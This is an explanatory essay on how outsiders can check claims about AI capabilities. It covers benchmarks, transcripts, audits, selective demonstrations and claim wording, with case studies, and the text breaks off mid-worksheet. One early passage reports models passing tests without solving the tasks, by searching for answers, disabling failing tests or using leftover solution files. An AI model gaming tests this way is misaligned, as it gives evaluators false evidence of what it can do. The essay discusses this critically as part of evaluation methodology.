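# How an outsider can check a claim about what an AI system can do

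## What it means to check someone else's claim

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a specific thing under stated conditions, either at a stated rate or at least once. Examples are "The model answers nine in ten graduate-level chemistry questions correctly" and "The model has proved a theorem that nobody had proved before". Developers publish such claims when they release a model, and academic groups, companies and government institutes publish others after testing one. Most people who use these claims to buy software, write rules or plan research had no part in producing them, and the developer often keeps the system's inner workings private. For them, checking a claim means finding out how well the available evidence supports it.

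Many capability claims rest on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. The harness is the software that gives the model the tasks, manages its tools and its context (the text it can take into account at one time), and collects its answers. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes the harness that runs a test and adds up the scores from the harness that lets a model act as an agent, calling tools and taking many steps towards a goal. A test of an agent therefore measures the model and its harness together, and the same model may score differently in another harness. A transcript is the full sequence of prompts, model outputs, tool calls and results in one run. The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an answer counts as correct.

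People who test AI systems use the word "evaluation" differently. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, uses it for a single set of tasks. The guide notes that others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. Testing practices are also unsettled. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice on which the American standards agency NIST sought comments until March 2026, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

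A source record is made when the event happens, such as the log that a harness writes while the model works. A table, slide or blog post written afterwards is a summary, however careful its author. A record's provenance is the documented account of who or what wrote it, when, and what anyone has done to it since. Provenance matters because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it (Zhao, 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*).

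### From the claim back to the raw events

An evidence chain is the linked records that lead from a published claim back to the raw events that support it. For example, a developer might announce that "model M solves 60% of 200 programming tasks". A technical report should give that figure, along with the count (120 of 200) and the test conditions. The figure comes from an analysis of a file with a score for each task. Each score comes from a transcript, which contains what M wrote and did and how the grader judged it. The transcripts are hard to interpret without the exact versions of the model, the harness, the grader and the tasks.

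If the developer publishes the sentence alone, the claim is too vague for an outsider to contradict. The 60% might be a rounded result on all 200 tasks or an exact one on a subset, and M might have had ten minutes or ten hours for each task.

If a developer publishes a figure without the analysis behind it, an outsider can't tell how the developer calculated it. Suppose the harness crashed on 12 of the 200 tasks. If the developer dropped those tasks, 113 successes out of 188 would also make 60%, but if the developer counted them as failures, 113 out of 200 would make 56.5%. The number of attempts matters even more. If M had a 26% chance of solving any task on a single, independent try, it would succeed at least once in three tries on about 60% of the tasks, but on all three tries on less than 2%. A developer could announce any of these figures as the share of tasks that M "solves".

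An outsider who has the score for each task can redo the arithmetic and see which tasks the system completed. All 120 successes might be short exercises, with every failure among the longer jobs that a buyer cares about. Outsiders need the file of scores to notice this, or to remove a faulty task and recalculate the result.

Transcripts can show whether a task was wrongly scored as a pass or a failure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists ways models have scored well without solving the task: they search for the answers online, disable the tests that their code fails, or find a solution file that someone left in the testing environment. The score file records each of these as a pass. Good work can also be scored as a failure. Anthropic describes tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader looked in only one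 place, so a correct script could fail. It also reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Someone who had only the scores would conclude that the model couldn't do these tasks.

Model and software versions are easy to overlook. According to the Network's guide, evaluators should record the model version, the company that served the model, the exact state of the test code and all the settings, because logs without these may later be impossible to interpret or reproduce. The model's name is not enough, because two providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. One may allow it a shorter context, or store its internal numbers at lower precision to save money. Without these records, an outsider who tests "model M" a month later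 and gets 48% cannot tell whether the claim was wrong or the test was run on something different.

A claim can be true even if its chain is broken. M may well solve 120 of the 200 tasks even if the developer has lost every transcript, but an outsider can no longer tell whether it does. Zhao therefore allows three verdicts on a claim that is specified well enough to audit: supported, contradicted or undecidable.

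### Testimony and evidence

Accepting the 60% because the developer said so means relying on testimony. An outsider can instead inspect the evidence by following the chain down to the transcripts. There is nothing wrong with relying on testimony, and nobody has time to inspect the evidence for most of what they believe. But testimony is only as good as the speaker's competence and sincerity. Inspection depends on the records and where they came from, and it can reveal something the speaker did not know.

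The same distinction applies within a single test. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends its run with the message "Your flight has been booked". A grader can check this by looking for the reservation in the airline's database. A grader that reads only the closing message has not checked whether the flight was booked.

An honest developer's claim can still be wrong or misleading, because the developer may have made a mistake, reported only some of its results, or been influenced by its interest in the outcome.

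Honest people make mistakes that they cannot see from the score. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, by the software vendor Arize, describes one. A newer model had outscored an older one on a test that involved database queries. The newer model tended to cap the number of rows each query returned, which happened to let it avoid a defect in the test harness. When an Anthropic engineer repaired the harness, much of the apparent improvement disappeared. The difference in scores was real, but the team had been ready to credit it to the wrong cause. An outsider can find it hard to tell such a mistake from deception, since the two may differ only in intention, but can usually set intention aside and check whether the score is sound.

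Reporting only the best of several results can mislead even when every reported number is accurate. Evaluators try out different prompts and settings before a final run, and the Network's guide tells them to do so on tasks other than those used for the reported result. The guide calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. If model M's true success rate is 60%, its score on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points from chance alone. If a team tried ten equally good configurations, and luck moved their scores independently, the best score would be about 65% on average. The team could report that figure in good faith, but an outsider who didn't know about the other nine configurations would expect too much of the model.

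Companies also have a financial interest in how their systems are assessed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural conflict of interest in companies that assess their own systems while competing on capability, speed and market position, and it points to the poor record in other industries of firms "checking their own homework". The paper is about safety and security, where companies are under pressure to find a system safe enough to release. The pressure is more obvious for capability claims, because customers pay for capability. This conflict is not evidence that a particular claim is false. But most of the difficulty in checking a claim is that the company knows far more about its system than anyone else and has an interest in the answer, while independent assessors, as the paper concedes, often lack the access they would need to do better.

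*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into AI policy in roughly this form in April 2020. Its contributors came from some thirty companies, universities and institutes. The report grew out of a workshop on trust in AI held a year earlier, and narrowed the subject to verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely. It observed that airline passengers trust the technologies, laws and institutions around a manufacturer, rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety. To give AI something comparable, it proposed institutional, software and hardware mechanisms. The institutional mechanisms were third-party audits, exercises in which people probe a system for ways to misuse it, bounties for finding flaws, and the sharing of incidents. The software mechanisms were audit trails,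 research into how models reach their outputs, and techniques for training on data without exposing it. The hardware proposals were secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public money for academic computing, so that researchers outside industry could test industry's claims. The report concentrated on claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy, but did not suggest that only those need checking, and it acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

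### Reproduction, replication and audit

"Reproduce" and "replicate" are synonyms in everyday English, and scientific fields have used them in contradictory ways. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes reproducibility from replicability. Reproducibility means obtaining consistent results from the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data.

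The simplest way to reproduce model M's 60% result is to run the developer's analysis code on the developer's file of scores. The numbers should match exactly. Running M again on the same 200 tasks may well give a different result, such as 58% or 63%, because a language model's output varies from run to run, even with the same inputs and code and at the setting meant to remove randomness. For computations like this, the National Academies accept agreement within a stated range. They also ask researchers to keep the output of any step that nobody can repeat exactly, which in a test of a language model means the transcripts.

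Reproducing a result shows that the published figure follows from the data and the code, but the figure can still be wrong. If M's grader passes an empty file, it will do so for everyone who reruns it. Even this limited check is often impossible. The National Academies found that systematic attempts to reproduce computational results in various fields had failed more than half the time, mainly because the original researchers had given too little detail about their data, code and workflow.

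Replication is a new test of the claim itself. Another team might write 200 fresh programming tasks of the same kind and difficulty, build its own harness and grader, and test M. Agreement would count for more here, because the second team is unlikely to have repeated the first team's accidents. It would still not prove the claim. A single failure would not refute it either, since the fresh tasks may be harder than they look, or the second team may have set the model up badly.

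Whether two results agree also depends partly on the criterion chosen. The National Academies hold that any such judgement must consider both the difference between the results and the uncertainty in each, and must specify beforehand which feature of the original result is being compared. If the second team finds 55% on its 200 tasks, the gap of five points is about what chance would produce between two tests of that size, so the results are consistent. A result of 45% on only 20 tasks would provide little evidence either way. The criterion can also change how well a whole field appears to replicate. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of psychologists, repeated 100 studies and found a statistically significant effect in 36% of the repetitions, compared with 97% of the originals. A year later Patil and colleagues used the same data but counted a study as replicated if the original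 and repeated effects differed by no more than chance would explain, and 77% met that criterion.

One authentic success is enough to prove a claim that a system did something at least once. Later failures, however many, don't disprove it, though they matter a good deal in judging how useful the capability is. The checker therefore needs assurance that the success occurred as described, which a new test cannot provide.

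An audit can sometimes supply that assurance. In an audit, someone who did not produce the records and systems examines them against stated criteria. An auditor with access to the developer's files could check whether all 200 runs of M took place, whether the team threw away an earlier and worse set, and whether the transcripts are the ones the harness wrote at the time. Rerunning the code or writing new tasks would not answer those questions. Audits also suit cases in which the developer has good reason to keep the records confidential.

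The drawback is that the public is again relying on testimony, now from the auditor, so it matters how independent the auditor is and how much access it had. Audits differ greatly in how much the auditor takes on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, distinguish audits that can rule out error from more demanding ones that could also rule out deception. They add that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. For example, an auditor who confirmed the 60% in March would have confirmed it only for the version of M that existed then.

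## What demonstrations, pictures and confident writing can show

Most people who encounter a capability claim see a video of the system at work, a picture, or a well-written post from the developer. Few see a transcript or an auditor's report. How strongly this material supports the claim depends on what the claim is and how the developer chose what to show.

### One success and a success rate

Suppose a system completes a task in 5% of independent attempts, and the developer films 60 attempts and publishes one that worked. The chance that all 60 fail is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the developer has a 95.4% chance of getting at least one success. A system that works 90% of the time would almost certainly produce one too, and the viewer would see the same clip. Because a publishable success is only about 1.05 times as likely from the 90% system as from the 5% system, the clip should hardly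 change anyone's estimate of the success rate.

If the developer had instead announced a single attempt in advance and promised to show the result whatever happened, a success would be 18 times as likely from the 90% system as from the 5% one. The footage could be identical with or without that promise, because it doesn't show how many attempts the developer made or the rule for publishing them. With more announced attempts, the evidence soon becomes strong. A system with a 50% success rate would succeed ten times in a row only about 0.1% of the time, and one with a 74% rate about 5% of the time.

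The same arithmetic applies to embarrassing failures. A system that succeeds 95% of the time has a 95.4% chance of failing at least once in 60 attempts. A screenshot of an absurd answer is therefore poor evidence that the system usually gets such questions wrong.

An AI system's results can vary widely between runs. In *agents in biology*, Luebbert describes how her team gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, the same prompt three times, asking it to collect Ebola virus sequences from a public database. The correct number was 266, but the model returned 106, then 15, then 5. The team then used each set to draw a family tree of the virus, from which biologists estimate when an outbreak began. A set collected by hand put the origin in January 2014, the model's first set put it in April 2014, and one of the later sets put it in 1922. The 1922 tree was obviously wrong. The tree from the model's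 first set lacked the sequences from Guinea but looked plausible, and a reader who saw only that picture would have had no reason to doubt it. To measure how often such systems succeed, the team used 120 different queries. Average accuracy across six systems ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%.

A single authentic recording can still prove that something has happened at least once. A product that outsiders can examine themselves, such as a working program, is better evidence because they don't have to trust the recording.

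Demonstrations are also better evidence when the audience chooses the inputs, because the developer cannot have searched beforehand for the few that work or prepared the answers. Handling twenty unexpected requests from a sceptical audience is a fairer test than handling twenty of the developer's own, though the sample is still small and people at a launch event tend to ask for similar things.

An unedited recording also shows things a clip can hide, such as how long the system took, how often it started again, and whether a person stepped in to help. It is harder to produce by luck, too, since a system that succeeds 5% of the time has less than a 1% chance of three successes in a row anywhere in 60 attempts. The developer may still have thrown away other recordings, just as a team can report the best of several evaluation runs, so the viewer needs to know how many recordings the developer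 made.

Editing can conceal how a demonstration was made. In December 2023, for example, Google launched its Gemini models with a video of about six minutes called *Hands-on with Gemini*. A person drew a duck, moved cups and made hand gestures while a voice commented with no noticeable delay. Viewers could easily think the model was watching live video and holding a spoken conversation. A note under the video disclosed that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. Google later told Bloomberg that it had made the video by giving the model still frames from the footage and written prompts.

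Google had published a post explaining how the team made the film, and the post was much better evidence than the film. In one scene the person silently makes the gestures for rock, paper and scissors, and the voice names the game. According to the post, the team had given Gemini pictures of the three gestures, asked what the person was doing, and hinted that it was a game. That supports the claim that Gemini could work out the game from three pictures and a hint, but not that it could follow a silent game as it happened, which is what most people thought they had seen. Google defended the film as an illustration of what people might build with Gemini, and said that the prompts and outputs were real. Even if both statements are true, the film is no evidence of how Gemini handled live video. The episode also doesn't show what today's models can do.

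### How pictures and prose affect belief

Psychologists have tested whether a picture or a certain style of writing makes people more likely to believe a claim, even when the picture or style adds no evidence. The results are mixed, and later studies have given little support to the best-known one.

In *Seeing Is Believing* (2008), David McCabe and Alan Castel gave 156 American undergraduates invented, poorly reasoned news articles about brain research. One argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing mathematics activate the same part of the brain. Each article came with an image of brain activity, a bar chart, or no picture at all. On a four-point scale, the students rated the scientific reasoning slightly higher on average when they had seen the brain image. Two further experiments with other materials gave similar results, and many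 later writers cited the study as proof that brain scans impress the public too easily.

Robert Michael and colleagues tried to build on this finding but could not replicate it. *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013) reports their ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, which used an article from the original study about detecting criminals with brain scans. When they combined their results with the original ones, the image raised agreement with the article's conclusion by about 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14). An effect that small, if it exists, would make little practical difference.

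Writing about the brain seems to impress people more than pictures of it. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues ran four experiments with 385 students for *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015). The students thought both good and circular explanations were better when they came with irrelevant sentences about neuroscience. Adding a brain scan to those sentences had no further effect.

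Ordinary photographs can change people's judgements too. Eryn Newman, who also worked on the ten brain-image experiments, led a study called *Nonprobative Photographs (or Words) Inflate Truthiness* (2012). Participants saw the names of celebrities and quickly judged a claim about each. Some participants judged the claim "This person is alive" and others judged "This person is dead". Some names came with a photograph of the celebrity at work, which was no help in deciding. When the name was unfamiliar, participants were more likely to accept either claim if there was a photograph. The photographs were therefore making whichever claim participants read seem true, rather than making the celebrities seem alive. Photographs had the same effect on general-knowledge claims, and a few words of uninformative description had about the same effect as a photograph.

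The effect is modest and depends on the setting. In a 2015 follow-up, Newman and colleagues found that it disappeared when some participants saw every claim with a photograph and the others saw every claim without one. People seem to respond to the contrast between a claim with a picture and one without. If so, a picture beside only one result in an announcement may make that result more believable than it would be if every result had a picture.

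Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed about 300 participants answers from several language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording so that an explanation sounded doubtful if the model's internal confidence was low, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

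Sunnie Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still relied on it too much in some cases. Impersonal wording such as "It is not clear" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

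In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about political issues. The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Readers evidently find a case stronger when it is full of specific statements, and a model can produce such statements without any records to support them.

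None of these experiments tested how people judge a developer's announcement about its own system, so the results don't show how much a good video or a long technical post inflates belief. As a precaution, a checker can still write the claim down in one plain sentence, remove the picture and the explanation, and ask what evidence is left.

### When prose and pictures help a checker

Detailed writing and pictures have also helped people judge work they had not seen. In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer describe how Robert Boyle reported his experiments in the 1660s. His pump removed most of the air from a glass vessel. The machine was expensive and leaked, and only a handful existed in Europe, so most of his readers would never see one working. Boyle invited witnesses to the trials and named some of them, but he also described the circumstances of each trial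 at great length and published engravings of his particular machine rather than an idealised diagram.

Shapin and Schaffer call the result "virtual witnessing". The reader pictures the scene so fully that attending or repeating the experiment seems unnecessary. Boyle also reported trials that went wrong. Two smooth marble discs cling together in ordinary air, and he expected them to fall apart when he pumped the air out. They did not. He blamed the air that remained in the vessel, but a reader could disagree.

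Shapin and Schaffer treat Boyle's detailed style partly as a technique for winning agreement, and detail wins agreement whether or not it is true. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes, Boyle's opponent, objected that the supposedly public experiments took place before a select group, and he attacked the pump for leaking. People generally needed to have seen a pump to build one, so Boyle's descriptions did not really let others repeat the work. But Hobbes and other critics could argue about the leaks because Boyle had described the apparatus. Smooth prose may be just as persuasive without giving an outsider anything to test. A detailed report is useful to a checker when it includes details that critics can find fault with, such as the number of attempts, the failures, the help that people gave, or the record a sentence comes from.

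### Anthropic's enzyme announcement

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September 2026, had detail of both kinds. It introduced the company's new biology laboratory and the laboratory's first result. According to the post, Claude had "autonomously discovered a novel enzyme system", with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which make DNA to match RNA, another molecule that carries genetic information. Claude had found genes for some of them in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Each enzyme's gene was beside a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA sequences. Anthropic named the family array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that uses short RNAs made from its row of repeats to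 guide a protein to the DNA it should cut. Biologists turned CRISPR into the best-known tool for editing genes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the social network X of "a molecular machine that we suspect could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Scripps News published a CNN report that shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly afterwards.

The research document behind the post makes a narrower case, and its summary does not mention gene editing. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe using Claude agents to survey reverse transcriptases across 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. They report that the virus's repeats produce plentiful RNA in separate units during infection. They take this as "suggesting" a system directed by a set of distinct RNAs, and they conclude that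 language models can "initiate biological discoveries".

The resemblance to CRISPR also has limits. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports from the document that the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins are absent, the gaps between repeats are several times longer than in CRISPR, and the team has not yet shown that the enzyme is active. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* adds that the laboratory work found several short RNAs but did not establish whether they interact with the enzyme. Salon quotes Dimitri Perrin of the Queensland University of Technology calling the system "CRISPR-like in its architecture", with no evidence that it is CRISPR-like in function. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate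 gene editing.

The summary in a later version of Anthropic's announcement describes an enzyme system "whose function is still unknown". But the comparison with CRISPR spread more widely than that caveat. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* and Goel (2026), *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, both claim gene editing in their headlines, although nobody had shown that the system could do this. Goel's article then correctly reports that the function was unknown and the work had not been peer reviewed. Both articles also treat the laboratory work as having validated the discovery. That work had confirmed that the repeats produce short RNAs, which is useful but falls well short of demonstrating a gene-editing tool.

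Whether the system was new depends on what "new" means, because the enzyme was already known. According to Diario TI, a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had described a reverse transcriptase of this kind in a jumbo phage, along with a noncoding stretch of DNA beside it. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and said its own contribution was recognizing the repeats beside it as part of a larger system.

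Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, also disputed that. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, gives his account. He came across the enzymes, which his group calls "jumbotrons", in 2022, and the group had found the associated repeats and protein more than a year before the announcement. A company he had advised filed a patent in 2023 that included the enzymes. The group had not yet published its findings. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said he had discussed the systems with Mestre for years and that many people in the field knew of them.

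Anthropic replied that it was not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system. This is consistent with Mestre's statement that his work was unpublished. Claude may have found something that several specialists already knew but that was missing from the literature. If Claude found it independently, their prior knowledge matters less for judging what Claude can do than for assigning scientific credit, because the discovery is just as hard when someone else has already made it privately, but it matters a great deal if Claude's finding was not independent.

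Mestre's group had used Claude for three years. He had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes, and the group had given it unpublished analysis of a 2022 experiment. Anthropic's team reported that its agents had retrieved the raw data from that experiment on their own. Mestre said Anthropic might have trained later models on his material. Anthropic answered that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

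Mestre told CNN that he could not show that the company had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

The agents had a broad task. According to the company, about 950 of them searched for 21 hours, picked out some 3,500 reverse transcriptases and narrowed them to 20. SMARTmania reports that the instructions did not mention repeats, and that the agent that noticed them was reading the DNA as plain text when it called the region "spectacular". Yoon and colleagues cite the session transcripts as evidence that Claude recognised the pattern this way, and link the behaviour to signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. If the transcripts are authentic and complete, they support the claim that an agent spotted the repeats without a person pointing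 to them much better than the announcement does. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London considered it a real shift that a system given a broad direction had to judge for itself what was interesting.

The scientists, however, had chosen the enzyme family, supplied five examples and, according to SMARTmania, told the agents to look for undescribed partner genes. People also carried out the laboratory experiments. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the document's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and described the agents as good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". The New York Times noted that Anthropic's scientists had not described the precise prompts they used. Those prompts would be better evidence of what "high-level direction" meant in practice than any expert's opinion.

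Even a full set of prompts and transcripts could not settle whether a later model had learned from Mestre's drafts. A model that had learned from them and one that had not been trained on them might both pick out the same stretch of DNA and write the same remark. The New York Times reviewed messages and other material from Mestre that seemed to show Claude extensively involved in his research. This is evidence that Claude received information about the enzymes, but not that a later model learned from it. Anthropic is best placed to know, but its denial is a statement about training data that outsiders have not seen.

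The search also resembles the 60 filmed attempts, because hundreds of agents examined thousands of candidates and the company announced one. The number of unsuccessful searches is irrelevant to the claim that Claude found this pattern. But someone deciding whether to pay for a similar search would need to know what happened to the other 19 finalists, and how often a new search finds anything that specialists think worth pursuing.

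## Stating the claim so that evidence can settle it

Much of the argument over Anthropic's enzymes was about the words "novel" and "autonomously", which the company used without defining, so specialists could agree on most of the facts and still disagree about the claim. A checker can avoid some of this trouble by rewriting the claim, before reading the records, to state what would support it and what would contradict it.

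A single ambiguous word can mislead. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, claimed on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on another eleven. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. Weil said the ten had been open for decades, and other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Bloom called it "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his website, "open" meant only that he personally did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published work that he had missed.

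"Found solutions" in Weil's post could mean that GPT-5 had located existing solutions to ten problems that Bloom's website listed as open. By Bloom's account that was true, and it was useful because the relevant papers can be hard to find. But most readers took the phrase to mean that GPT-5 had solved ten problems that nobody had solved before, and the papers GPT-5 found were enough to contradict that. The researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake.

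The website's label recorded only what one person knew. Finding out whether a problem was unsolved required a literature search, which GPT-5 had just done. If the researchers had written down what they meant by "unsolved" and which record would show it, they would probably have noticed that the label couldn't show this. The episode doesn't show what later models can prove.

### Four elements and three verdicts

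Zhao gives a method for writing such claims down. A claim about an AI agent is auditable if its author specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy that the agent is supposed to follow, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that the check requires, which must be obtainable, and who writes them
- the decision rule, which says what findings would support or contradict the claim

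The method comes from professional assurance, in which a practitioner tests an organisation's statement against criteria. ISAE 3000, an international standard for this work, requires the practitioner to check first whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained.

Zhao's main example is an invented firm whose AI agent sends emails. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", without naming a period, a record or a version of its rules. Zhao turns this into the claim that every email the agent sent to an outside address with an attachment in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a particular policy. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve the recipient and the attachment before the email is sent. The evidence comes from three logs: one that the agent writes, one from the server that issues approvals, and one from the gateway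 that all external mail must pass through.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it allows a person to approve several documents at once. Making a claim testable often means narrowing it. A checker who confirms the narrow version hasn't confirmed the original, so it helps to keep the two side by side.

The March claim is contradicted if the records show that even one email broke the policy. It is supported only if there is evidence that the records captured every email in scope and that all of them complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. In the example, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation for one email, but the server's complete log contains no approval for it, so the claim is contradicted. For another email, the firm had lost the server's log for the relevant hour. The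 loss doesn't prove that the email lacked approval, so whether it complied is undecidable.

A claim can also be too vague to receive any verdict. "Our agent is safe" doesn't meet Zhao's definition, whatever the logs show. Calling it undecidable would wrongly suggest that a lost record could have settled it.

Zhao's definition is about whether an agent followed a rule. The changes below, which are not Zhao's, adapt it to claims about what a system can do. The claim needs a task and a standard of success instead of a policy, including the version of the benchmark and the grader. It also needs the system (model version, harness, tools and settings) and the runs (number of attempts and dates) instead of the agent's actions over a period. The parts about the records and who writes them stay almost the same.

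The decision rule depends on the kind of capability claim. One success settles a claim that a system has done something at least once, and only a complete record of the attempts can contradict it, which reverses Zhao's asymmetry. A claim about a success rate needs a rule that sets the number of runs, the margin of error, and how to count crashes and disputed answers. For example, if the developer of model M claims that it solves 60% of 200 tasks, the rule should determine whether 57% on a new set of tasks would contradict the claim.

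The rule may also need a point of comparison. Zhao gives the example of a tool that looks for AI agents with more permissions than their tasks require. The test covered 1,187 agent configurations from six sources and used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. One set of detection rules scored 0.654 overall, while flagging every configuration would score 0.601. On individual sources, the detection rules scored between 0.411 and 0.961, and on two they did slightly worse than flagging everything. "The tool detects excessive permissions" would be a poor summary of these results. A better claim would name the sources and say, for each one, how far the tool must outscore flagging everything.

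Zhao has not tested the auditing method, and the email case is a teaching example. No one knows how often two checkers would fill in the same worksheet differently.

### Criteria and constructs

Some claims are hard to rewrite because they concern something nobody can measure directly. In *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish criteria, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from constructs, which cannot, such as intelligence. They advise policymakers to decide which one a claim is about, state the claim explicitly, and then ask whether the evidence fits it. A high score in arithmetic may show that a model would make a good calculator, but it is weak evidence that the model is intelligent.

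Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. Experts with doctorates answer only 65% of them correctly. Developers have used high scores on GPQA to claim that their models can do graduate-level scientific reasoning. The researchers consider three claims that someone might base on the same score.

One paper considers three claims that a model's score on GPQA might be used to support. The narrowest is that the model can accurately answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The paper finds that GPQA mostly supports this, because experts wrote the questions and the results carry over to other graduate-level tests. A broader claim is that the model can answer such questions across specialised scientific fields. This would need more evidence, such as results on questions in medicine and engineering and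 on questions without a list of answers to choose from. The broadest claim is that the model has a general ability to reason, which the paper finds largely unsupported. Evidence for it would have to include different types of reasoning, comparisons with established reasoning tests, and problems from outside science, such as logic puzzles.

The score could be accurate in all three cases. Rerunning the test or inspecting every transcript would not help justify the broadest claim, so a checker should compare the claim with the test before examining the records.

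The brief lists five questions for that comparison. Does the test cover all the relevant cases? Does it agree with an established measure of the same thing? Does it measure the intended ability, or something else such as skill at taking tests? Do the results hold in other settings? What are the consequences of interpreting and using the results this way? The answers involve judgement, and Salaudeen and colleagues describe their own ratings of GPQA as subjective.

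Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, describe how to measure a broad concept by first defining it explicitly, then designing a test that fits the definition, and only then collecting measurements. They argue that people who work on machine learning tend to skip the definition. A developer who wants to measure "reasoning", for example, might define it as working out the answer to an unfamiliar problem from stated premises, write a set of logic puzzles, and score a model on them. A critic could then say whether the fault lay in the definition, the puzzles or the scoring. Without the definition, the two might argue about the score while meaning different things by "reasoning".

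### A worksheet for an ARC-AGI-3 score

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the aim.

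The score depends on whether the system finishes and on how many actions it takes compared with people. An action is a move that affects the game, so thinking doesn't count. For the human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

The foundation ran its own tests of Astra and published the results on the day of the release in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The tests used two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's developer designed to manage context. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

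"Saturates" has no agreed threshold. It usually means that scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish good systems from better ones. The worksheet below sets the threshold at 95%.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | GPT-6 Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" (OpenAI, 3 September 2026) |
| Task and standard of success | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games, which developers don't receive in advance; score based on the number of actions |
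| System | GPT-6 Astra at any of six levels of reasoning effort, in (a) the Standard harness or (b) the Provider Adapter harness |
| Runs | One for each combination of harness and reasoning level |
| Records and writers | Scores, costs and replays of games (ARC Prize); Astra's hidden reasoning (OpenAI's system, not visible to ARC Prize) |
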